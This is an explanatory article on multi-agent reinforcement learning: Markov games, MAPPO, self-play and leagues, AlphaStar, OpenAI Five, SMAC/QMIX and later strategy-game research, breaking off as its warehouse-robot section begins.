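# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in strategy games, warehouses and robot soccer, and what safety requires of it

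## What multi-agent reinforcement learning is and how its agents are trained

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), a branch of machine learning, several decision-makers learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each one's actions affect the others' results. MARL combines reinforcement learning, the study of how a decision-maker can learn from rewards, with game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction. Its best-known results come from the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Researchers also use it to coordinate fleets of warehouse robots and to train robots that play soccer.

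### One learning agent

An agent is a decision-maker that observes, acts and receives reward. For example, a single robot has to travel from one end of a warehouse aisle to the other. The aisle is eleven cells long and one cell wide, with a small passing bay beside the middle cell. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s^t$, here the robot's position. The robot takes an action $a^t$ (forward, back, left, right or wait), the environment moves to a new state, and the robot receives a reward $r^t$, which is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. This model is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

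The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters to raise the expected discounted return:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r^0 + \gamma r^1 + \gamma^2 r^2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, arrival after ten moves is worth $0.95^9 \approx 0.63$ and arrival after twelve moves about 0.57, so the quicker trip scores higher. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) also interpret $1 - \gamma$ as the chance that the process ends after any given step, for instance because a battery fails.

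The reward scores what the robot did without indicating what it should have done. The robot therefore has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some will turn out badly. Many methods also learn a value function $V(s)$, which estimates the return from state $s$ onward under the current policy.

### Several agents: the Markov game

Now put a second robot at the far end of the aisle, heading the other way. What happens next depends on both robots' actions, and the standard model for this is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of:

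- a set of agents, numbered $1$ to $n$;
- a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which depend on the whole joint action;
- a reward function $R_i(s, a, s')$ for each agent.

In the aisle, a state is a pair of positions, one for each robot. There are twelve positions (eleven cells and the bay) and the robots cannot share one, so there are 132 states. Suppose neither robot moves when both try to enter the same cell or to swap cells, and each robot earns 1 when it arrives. If both keep driving forward, they block each other in the middle and neither earns anything. If robot 1 pulls into the bay, it arrives after twelve moves and robot 2 after eleven, for returns of about 0.57 and 0.60. If robot 2 pulls in instead, the returns are swapped.

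Real robots can seldom observe the whole state. Under partial observability, agent $i$ receives only an observation $o_i$, which may be incomplete or noisy, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ depends on its history of observations $h_i$. A robot whose camera reaches three cells needs that history because the other robot may have entered the bay a moment ago and dropped out of view, leaving only an empty aisle in the current image. In principle an agent could keep an exact probability for every possible state, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. Practical systems often use recurrent neural networks, which compress the history into an internal memory of fixed size.

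The reward functions determine what kind of problem the agents face. In a cooperative setting, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive setting, their goals are opposed, and with two agents one's gain is usually the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Mixed settings combine cooperation and competition. Albrecht and colleagues treat a warehouse fleet as a cooperative problem and competitive games as problems in which agents have opposed goals, which fits a one-against-one match of StarCraft II. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, also count opposed groups of agents as adversarial, which fits Dota 2 and robot soccer, where teammates cooperate against another team.

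These labels depend on how the designer writes the reward, and the warehouse can easily end up in the mixed class. With individual rewards, each robot in the aisle does slightly better if the other gives way. If both robots instead earn 1 for every arrival, each collects about 1.17 whichever of them uses the bay, so the conflict disappears, although they still have to settle on which of them will use it.

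A system is safety-critical when its failure can injure people or cause serious damage. A heavy robot that shares a floor with workers can be safety-critical, but StarCraft II and Dota 2 are not, because a bad policy in those games only loses a match.

### What several learners add to the problem

From one agent's viewpoint, the other agents are part of the environment. For robot 1 in the aisle, the probability of the next state is

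$$P(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

and $\pi_2$ changes whenever robot 2 learns something. This is non-stationarity. If robot 2 gives way in most early encounters, robot 1 learns to drive straight on. Robot 2 may then learn to hold its ground, and what robot 1 learned is now wrong. Old experience goes stale for the same reason. Albrecht and colleagues describe a chess learner that goes on training on stored games in which a weak opening won, long after its opponent has found the reply. They also note that the known proofs that MARL converges cover only restricted classes of games, in some cases just two agents with two actions each.

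Agents that learn simultaneously can also settle on a worse outcome than they could reach together. In the stag hunt, a game from game theory, two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both choose stag, each gets a reward of 4. If only one chooses stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. If both choose hare, each gets 2. Early in training both agents choose more or less at random, so choosing stag earns an average reward of 2 and choosing hare earns 2.5. Each agent drifts toward hare, which makes stag even less rewarding for the other, and the pair can get stuck at 2 each instead of 4.

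Credit assignment is the problem of working out which action earned a reward. A single agent has to identify which of its earlier actions did so. Several agents also have to work out whose action it was, which is hard when they share a reward. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a foraging task in which robots of different strengths lift items together. Three robots try to lift, two succeed, and all three receive +1. The third robot was too weak to contribute, yet ordinary learning strengthens its useless action as well. One remedy compares the reward with what the team would have received had that robot done something else, such as nothing. But it is often unclear what should count as doing nothing, and the comparison requires estimating what would have happened.

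The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten have $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625. A central learner that chooses for the whole fleet has to search among all these combinations. Splitting the decision among agents leaves each with five options but introduces the difficulties above. In another foraging task, with only two agents, Albrecht and colleagues compared a central learner, which had 36 joint actions to explore in every state, with two independent learners that had six actions each. Both approaches eventually found the best solution, but the independent learners found it sooner.

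The number of agents also matters for assurance. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a trustworthy team needs reliable interaction between agents as well as reliable individual policies, and that the team's behaviour becomes more complex with each added agent.

### Centralised training, decentralised execution

The usual answer to these difficulties is centralised training with decentralised execution. Training mostly takes place in a simulator, where the software has every robot's position and actions, and the learning algorithm uses all of this information. Each policy takes only its own agent's observations as input, because a robot on the warehouse floor or the pitch may have only its own sensors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to cooperative MARL. It requires gathering the training information in one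 place, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) counts as a weakness where privacy or distance makes that impossible.

A common implementation of the idea uses an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a value function that helps train the actor. Because the critic is needed only during training, its input can include any information in the simulator.

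The actor learns by policy gradient, which makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. The advantage $A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ measures how much better or worse the action turned out. Suppose the critic values the current state of the aisle at 0.40, and robot 1 pulls into the bay, which leads to a state worth 0.60. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.95$, the advantage is $0.95 \times 0.60 - 0.40 = 0.17$, so the update makes pulling in more likely.

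A large update can wreck a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, reduces that risk by maximising a clipped objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

The ratio $\rho$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action had probability 0.5 under the old policy, raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.6 when the advantage is positive, and lowering it helps only down to 0.4 when the advantage is negative. Because each step stays small, PPO can use the same batch of experience for several updates. The clip limits how quickly the policy changes in training but does not restrict what a robot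 may do.

Multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO, is PPO with a critic that receives more information than any single agent. In the aisle, each robot's policy would work from its own camera while the critic took in both positions. The critic's estimate would then already account for a traffic jam behind a rack, so robot 1's advantage would reflect its own choice more than the bad luck of meeting a robot it could not observe. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested MAPPO against established methods on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The tests included small StarCraft battles in which each agent controls a single unit. On a map with 27 marines against 30, MAPPO won about 94% of games in its better configuration, compared with 39% for QMIX, which learns a value function for each agent and combines them into a team value.

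It is less clear how much of this is due to the extra information. Yu and colleagues also ran independent PPO, in which the critic receives only the agent's own observations, and it came close to MAPPO on most of the StarCraft maps. The gap was wider on the 27-marine map, where independent PPO won about 70% of games. It was also wider in the five-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot look at their own cards, where MAPPO averaged 23.0 points and independent PPO 20.8. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of critic formally and by experiment, and concluded that a central critic is not strictly better. Together, the results support using PPO in cooperative tasks more strongly than they support always centralising the critic.

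Yu and colleagues gave interchangeable agents a single shared network. This parameter sharing speeds up learning because every agent's experience improves the same policy, but it can cause problems when identical agents need to do different things. If two robots approach the bay from opposite sides with mirror-image views and the same deterministic policy, they will both pull in or both drive on. Adding an identity number to each robot's input can let them act differently, though in practice a single network does not always represent several distinct roles.

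### Self-play

In competitive games, an agent also needs an opponent to train against. In self-play, this opponent is a current or earlier version of the agent's own policy, so it is always available and improves as the agent does. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached champion level in backgammon this way in the 1990s.

Training each version of a policy only to beat the previous one can go in circles, as it does in this example from rock-paper-scissors. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, so a chart of win rates against the latest opponent would show steady success. Yet the fourth version is identical to the first and loses every game to the second. The only policy that no opponent can beat on average chooses each move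 with probability one third, and this training never produces it.

Fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, replaces the latest opponent with the average of all past play. Each player counts the other's past moves and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Albrecht and colleagues trace the first ten rounds for two players who both happen to open with rock:

| Rounds | Both players choose | Frequencies so far (rock, paper, scissors) |
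|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 2–4 | paper | 0.25, 0.75, 0.00 |
| 5–9 | scissors | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 |
| 10 | rock | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 |

The moves keep cycling, but each round shifts the average less than the last, and the frequencies approach one third each. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this convergence holds for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The result applies only to the average, and a fictitious player's move in any given round is predictable, so the policy worth keeping is the mixture of all the moves it has played, weighted by frequency.

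Fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver introduced in 2015, extends this to games with many successive moves. Each agent uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best reply to its opponents' average policy, and supervised learning to train a second policy to imitate its own past behaviour. AlphaStar in StarCraft II and OpenAI Five in Dota 2 used a related remedy, training against past as well as current versions of their policies. Robinson's theorem does not apply to these systems, because their best replies are only approximate.

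## Real-time strategy games: StarCraft II and Dota 2

Players of a real-time strategy game gather resources, build forces and fight over a map, all in continuous time. They can see only the parts of the map near their own units. Learning systems have beaten professionals in two such games. DeepMind's AlphaStar did so in Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five did so in Valve's Dota 2.

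AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are multi-agent in different ways. One AlphaStar network commands an entire side, which can have hundreds of units, so a match has only two agents. In training, however, twelve networks learn at the same time by playing each other and saved copies. OpenAI Five has five agents on a team, one for each character. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a common research benchmark, treats every unit as an agent.

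### How AlphaStar chooses an action

A StarCraft II match is usually one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings and call for different strategies. Players start with a small base and a few workers, and a player who loses every building loses the match. A typical game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. A decision to invest in the economy may take minutes to produce an advantage, and an attack the player failed to scout can end the game before then.

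*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes the AlphaStar system in full. At each step the network receives a list of up to 512 units with their types, positions and health, a coarse map of 128 by 128 cells, and figures such as the player's current resources. The list omits enemy units that AlphaStar's own units cannot see. As on a human player's screen, a movable camera shows one area in detail, and the network gets less information about enemy units outside that area. A recurrent memory carries information from earlier in the match.

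An action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before the next observation. These parts combine into about $10^{26}$ possible actions per step. The network copes with this number by choosing one part at a time, each conditional on the parts already chosen. In simplified form:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \pi(\text{type} \mid h)\;\pi(\text{delay} \mid h, \text{type})\;\pi(\text{units} \mid h, \text{type}, \text{delay})\;\pi(\text{target} \mid h, \text{type}, \text{delay}, \text{units})$$

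Here $h$ is the history of observations and actions. The network first picks one of several hundred action types, such as moving or building a worker. It then picks the units from its list, and finally a target unit or a point on a 256 by 256 grid. Each choice has at most tens of thousands of options.

### Learning from human games

AlphaStar's training began with imitation. The team trained a network for each race to predict the human player's next action, using 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%. They then refined the networks on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Imitation alone produced agents that ranked above 84% of human players.

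In the reinforcement learning that follows, the main reward depends only on the result of the match: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. Such a sparse reward makes new strategies very hard to discover. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries air units, it will handle them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. It would have to stumble on thousands of well-chosen steps in a row to find out that air units can win.

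Human data preserves such strategies in two other ways. First, training penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy and the imitation policy, which is zero when the two give every action the same probability and grows as they move apart. Second, in some training games the agent earns extra reward for following a strategy summary taken from a random human game. The summary includes the first 20 units and buildings that the player made. In the matches against people, AlphaStar received no summary and chose its own strategy.

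The team tested each component in smaller experiments, with one map, Protoss against Protoss, and a limited number of training steps. They rated the agents on an internal scale where a player that never acts has 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" opponent has 603. Reinforcement learning without any human data reached only 149. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning that started from the imitation policy reached 1,020. Adding the penalty, which kept the policy from drifting away from human play, raised this to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. Starting from human-like play therefore helped a great deal, but reinforcement learning added little to imitation without the penalty.

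AlphaStar also uses centralised training. During training, its value function receives the opponent's observations as well as its own, but the policy never receives the opponent's. In an experiment against a fixed set of opponents, the average win rate was 82% with this extra information and 22% without it. Yu and colleagues found much smaller gaps between central and independent critics in most cooperative StarCraft battles, but the tasks differ a good deal. In a full match, the outcome can depend on an army that the player has not yet scouted, and a critic with no information about that army largely cannot predict the result.

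A further technique deals with the length of the games. Suppose a player expands at the right moment and then throws away an army five minutes later. The loss counts against the expansion as well as the blunder. AlphaStar's "upgoing" policy update, UPGO, replaces the ordinary return with

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G_{t+1} & \text{if the next action was at least as good as expected} \\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

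The return therefore uses the actual results as long as play goes well. When the next action is worse than expected, the calculation stops and uses the value function's estimate instead, so the good expansion still gets credit. In the same fixed-opponent test, UPGO raised the average win rate from 73% to 82%.

### The league

In StarCraft II, army compositions can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so plain self-play can get stuck in cycles here too. Fictitious self-play, which trains an agent against all its past versions equally, avoids this in theory, but DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that it did not produce strong agents in this game. Once an agent has improved, it beats most of its past versions nearly every time and learns little from those games.

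Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses opponents by how well the agent does against them. If $x_B$ is the agent's chance of beating opponent $B$, the agent meets $B$ with probability proportional to $f(x_B)$. The default is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. An alternative, $f(x) = x(1-x)$, favours opponents near the agent's own level. For an agent with three possible opponents and $p = 2$, the two rules give these shares:

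| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Share of games, hardest first | Share of games, similar level |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |

Under the first rule, a rare strategy that beats the agent gets most of the training time, even if every other opponent in the pool is easy. With uniform sampling, it would get only the same share as each of the hundreds of other opponents.

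AlphaStar's league also includes agents trained to find weaknesses in other agents. It trains twelve agents at once and periodically adds a frozen copy of each to the pool of opponents.

- **Main agents** (three, one per race) are the ones meant for use. They spend 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on prioritised games against every past player in the league. The other 15% go to past main agents that they can no longer beat and to past main exploiters. Their training never restarts.
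- **Main exploiters** (three, one per race) play only against main agents. An exploiter that wins fewer than 20% of its games can practise on earlier copies of the main agents, chosen near its own level. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league stores a copy and resets the exploiter to the imitation policy.
- **League exploiters** (six, two per race) play prioritised games against all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league can handle. After storing a copy, the league resets them with a probability of 25%.

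An exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player. It may win with a single trick that any prepared opponent would defeat, and the main agent then has to learn the defence. The league's records contain about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles (with every win rate at least 70%) that involve at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involve main agents alone. The main agents had mostly stopped cycling through strategies that beat one another, while the exploiters kept producing specialised counter-strategies.

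In the smaller experiments, main agents that trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents without any exploiters. An equal mix of self-play and prioritised games scored 1,540, self-play alone 1,519, prioritised games alone 1,273 and uniform fictitious self-play, the method with a convergence proof, 1,143. Self-play alone rated almost as high as the mix, but a rating against a fixed set of test opponents can hide an agent's failure to retain what it learned against earlier versions. Agents trained by self-play alone forgot the most. Their win rate against the past version they found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other methods.

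### AlphaStar against human players

League training lasted 44 days, used 32 of Google's TPU chips for each of the twelve agents, and created almost 900 players. The three main agents then played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, Blizzard's public matchmaking service. Their final ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Under Blizzard's rating model, the 440-point gap between the Protoss and Zerg agents means that the Protoss agent would win about 78% of games between them.

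DeepMind had limited the agents' speed, because a program that can issue thousands of precise commands a minute may win without much strategy. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. As Zerg it averaged 259 actions per minute on the game's own counter, compared with 317 for its human opponents. It took about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act, and on average waited another 370 milliseconds before its next observation. AlphaStar still had some advantages, since its interface provided details that people have to remember or infer, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked with the team and co-authored the paper, judged the conditions fair.

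These limits were tighter than those in DeepMind's exhibition matches of December 2018, when an earlier version beat Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. That version had no camera restriction, could act more often, and played only one race on one map. A prototype with the camera restriction then lost a single game to Komincz.

The Battle.net results measure how well AlphaStar did against opponents who did not know they were playing it. The final agents played only 30 games per race, on four maps. Vinyals and colleagues state that the test does not directly measure how far people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Komincz said after the later tests that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

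### OpenAI Five: five agents with one network

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and spends gold on items that make the hero stronger. A team wins by destroying a central building, the "ancient", in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so it makes around 20,000 decisions per hero in each game.

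*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which consists of five copies of one network with about 159 million parameters. Each copy controls one hero and has its own recurrent memory. A Dota 2 team shares its members' observations, so the five copies receive almost identical inputs of about 16,000 numbers, plus an extra input that identifies the hero each copy controls. The copies also pool part of their processed information. OpenAI Five is therefore a weak test of decentralised execution, because a team of robots with separate cameras and an unreliable radio link would have much less information.

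The policies learned from reinforcement learning without imitating human games. OpenAI used PPO and a shaped reward, which pays for intermediate results that experienced players consider useful. The team chose most of the weights at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game. They include:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | whole team |
| Destroying an outermost enemy tower | 2.25 | whole team |
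| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero |
| Dying | −1 | the hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero |
| Each second outside the assigned part of the map | −0.15 | the hero |

The reward for a kill is negative because a kill also brings gold and experience, which earn large rewards of their own. The deduction brings the total down to a sensible level. OpenAI added the last row to correct the agents' habit of moving as a group of five, which won fights early but gave up resources elsewhere. Heroes were assigned to areas during training, though a later experiment indicated that this had made little difference.

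Each hero's reward then has the enemy team's average reward subtracted from it, which makes the game zero-sum. A further adjustment, "team spirit", controls how much teammates share. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. With $\tau = 0.3$, the first hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With $\tau = 1$, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI started with a low $\tau$ so that each agent got a clear signal about its own actions, then raised it to 1 during training. This is a practical way to handle the credit-assignment problem, because agents learn individual skills before they optimise for the team.

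A shaped reward can still fail to reflect how likely an agent is to win. While debugging, one member of the team found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unmodified version. The team's explanation is that training missed this change because it left the shaped reward about the same. In a smaller experiment, the team rewarded only the result of the game. The agents learned far more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written program consistently, so the main benefit of shaping was faster learning.

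OpenAI Five trained against itself, without a league of exploiters. The latest policy played itself in 80% of training games and an older version in the other 20%. Each older version $i$ had a score $q_i$, and the system selected it with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. When the latest policy beat an older version, that version's score fell by $0.01/(N p_i)$, where $N$ is the number of stored versions. If the latest policy lost, the score stayed the same. The system therefore kept using versions that could still win and gradually stopped selecting the rest.

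This training ran from June 2018 to April 2019 and used up to 1,536 graphics processors to update the network. During those ten months, Valve changed the game and OpenAI changed the network's inputs and structure. The team carried the learned parameters over about twenty times, using techniques they call surgery. They then trained a second agent from scratch on the final setup, which took two months and about a fifth of the computing. The second agent beat the original in more than 98% of games. Surgery had saved time during development but had left the first agent weaker than it could have been.

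### OpenAI Five against human players

OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professional teams at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to nil.

A win over one team in two games does not rule out weaknesses that other players could find. OpenAI therefore opened the system to the public for four days, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. The system won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. The win rate includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Most of these were probably lost already, but even without them, OpenAI Five won 99.0% of its games.

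The matches used a reduced version of Dota 2. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules also determined some of the decisions that human players make themselves: which items to buy, which to keep at hand, the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and how to control the courier that delivers purchases. Berner and colleagues argue that the small hero pool was not a fundamental limit, because early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower, but they did not continue that experiment to professional strength.

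AlphaStar played the complete game of StarCraft II but relied heavily on human data. OpenAI Five left out parts of Dota 2 but used almost no human data, only item choices from human games that helped to randomise purchases in training. Neither project shows that reinforcement learning alone can master a full game of this size.

### One agent for each unit

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), released in 2019 by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, is a set of small StarCraft II battles with no economy or buildings. Every unit on the learning side is a separate agent that observes only what is within its own sight range. The agents share a team reward, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. This setup resembles a group of robots much more closely than AlphaStar does. For example, a marine that can observe three enemies has to decide which to shoot without knowing what a teammate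 across the field can observe. But the enemy never learns, so SMAC does not test how a team copes with opponents that adapt.

QMIX, which Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, became one of the standard methods for such battles. Each agent $i$ learns a function $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ that scores its possible actions from its own history of observations. During training, a mixing network combines these scores and the full state into an estimate of the team's return:

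$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_n;\, s), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every agent } i$$

The inequality is the monotonic mixing condition, which means that raising one agent's score can never lower the team's score. So if every agent picks the action with its own highest score, the joint action has the highest $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The mixing network is therefore needed only for training in the simulator, and finding the best joint action doesn't require searching through all of them.

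The drawback is that QMIX cannot represent tasks where the better action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment. Suppose two units face a strong enemy. If both attack, they kill it and the team gets a reward of 8. If only one attacks, that unit dies and the team gets −12. If both wait, nothing happens.

| | Unit 2 attacks | Unit 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1 attacks** | 8 | −12 |
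| **Unit 1 waits** | −12 | 0 |

Unit 1 should attack if unit 2 attacks and wait if unit 2 waits. But unit 1 has a single score for each action. If attacking has the higher score, the monotonic condition forces $Q_{\text{tot}}$ to be at least as high for attacking in both columns, which is wrong in the second. If waiting has the higher score, the first column is wrong. So no combination of scores and a monotonic mixing function can reproduce this table.

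Training then produces only an approximation, which depends on the actions the units happened to try. If each unit independently waits in 80% of the training data, the monotonic table with the smallest average squared error assigns 0 to waiting together and about −9.8 to the other three cells. Both units then learn to wait, and they never earn the 8 for attacking together. With more joint attacks in the data, the best fit would favour attacking. Later methods relax the condition but are usually harder to train.

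Benjamin Ellis and colleagues found that on many SMAC maps, a policy could win a substantial share of games when the only information it had about the battle was how many time steps had passed. The same units started in the same places every time, so the agents could memorise a sequence of moves. The revised benchmark, SMACv2, randomises unit types and starting positions, and gives each type of unit its real sight and attack range, where SMAC used the same values for all. Agents now have to respond to what they observe. The 94% that MAPPO scored with 27 marines against 30 comes from the original benchmark, so memorised moves may account for part of it.

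### Later work on strategy games

Few laboratories can afford to train at AlphaStar's scale. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's method as faithfully as they could and ran it on a system that produced game data at 1/73 of the original speed. Training still made the agent stronger, but in several attempts the main agent ended up relying on one of two simple early attacks, and the whole league used few kinds of units. The team suspected that the agents had not explored enough.

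They remedied this by supplying more knowledge from outside. They trained several versions of the imitation policy, each on human games with a particular unit or strategy, and started exploiters from these. They also wrote down some basic rules, such as which building a unit requires, and trained the main agent to follow them where they applied. After 57 days of training on 144 graphics processors, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players, losing once to a Grandmaster. The agent played only Zerg, on one map, and without AlphaStar's camera restriction. Han and colleagues could not get it rated on Battle.net, so its strength cannot be compared directly with AlphaStar's.

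ROA-Star, which Tencent researchers presented in 2023, changed the league. According to *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, its exploiters receive explicit goals, which makes them better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's unconditioned ones. The agents also learn to model the opponent's strategy and respond to it during the match. The paper claims that the resulting agent is superhuman and better than AlphaStar, with orders of magnitude less computing. That comparison is hard to check independently because DeepMind published AlphaStar's game records, pseudocode and network details but not its trained networks, so other teams cannot play against the version that reached Grandmaster.

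More recent work often uses simpler games and focuses more on controlling the agent's strategy. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) uses MicroRTS, a small research game. The policy takes readable commands about the economy, the types of unit to build, the army's posture and the use of workers. A separate component chooses the commands based on what it has observed of the opponent. Each command has a target success rate of 80%, and its weight in training rises while the policy is below that target.

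Leenders and colleagues compared this system with an ordinary PPO policy that had the same basic architecture, training budget and self-play league. Against RAISocketAI, the strongest opponent, which neither system had met in training, the ordinary policy won 1% of games and the new one 34%. Against another unfamiliar opponent, the win rate rose from 55% to 97%. A fixed set of commands for each opponent did equally well, so the experiments do not support the explanation that the system won more by adapting its strategy to the opponent. Training with varied commands seems to have produced a better policy, although they ran each method only once and tested on one map.

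They also checked whether the commands had any effect by replaying the same situation with different commands. A command for heavy units changed every new military unit to that type. In training, the policy had met the success criterion for the command to go on the offensive 79% of the time, but in these tests the army stood no further forward than under the command to defend. One reason was that the system issued the offensive command mainly in situations where the policy would have met the criterion anyway. A learned policy can thus satisfy a measured constraint without responding to the instruction.

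*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for controlling units in small StarCraft battles without neural networks. The method represents the battlefield as a grid, in which friendly units add positive values around them and enemies add negative ones, and compresses the grid into a short code. It then uses a table of learned values to choose how finely to divide the units into groups, and another table to choose a hand-written tactic for each group, such as concentrating fire or retreating. People can read both tables directly. Bai and colleagues report results competitive with deep reinforcement learning across six scenarios, using less training data, but the method depends on people having written suitable tactics beforehand.

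Language models can play StarCraft II too, if software describes the match to them in text and turns their replies into commands. Weiyu Ma and colleagues built such an interface in 2023, and their language-model player defeated the built-in opponent at its fifth difficulty level. AlphaStar's imitation policy had already beaten that opponent at its seventh level in most games, before any reinforcement learning.

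The largest public tests of learned play in these games still date from 2019. TStarBot-X did not repeat AlphaStar's results across all three races, and OpenAI never trained a full-strength agent for the 100 heroes it had left out. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that StarCraft II research has concentrated on one-against-one matches, although the game supports up to 12 players. Researchers have paid much less attention to full team matches, where each player commands an army and has to coordinate with allies.

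## Warehouse robots: assigning tasks and routing fleets

Running a fleet of warehouse robots requires deciding which robot takes which task, which route it follows, and how its motors carry out each move. In a sorting centre, the operator also has to decide which destination each exit chute serves. Conventional software can make all of these decisions, and researchers have tried machine learning on most of them.

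| Decision | Conventional method | Use of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Which worker or robot takes which task | Fixed rules or optimisation | MARL policies, tested in simulation |
| Which destination each chute serves | Rules that react to the current load | MARL policies, tested in simulation |
| Which route each robot follows | Search on a map of the floor | Learned policies, and search with learned guidance |
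| How the motors carry out a move | Fixed controllers | None in the fleet systems described here |

The first three decisions are based on a model in which the floor is a grid or network of locations and a robot moves from one location to the next in a single step. This simplification makes fleets of hundreds of robots manageable, but it leaves out braking distance, wheel slip and the exact position of a person's foot.

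### A manager, workers and a route planner

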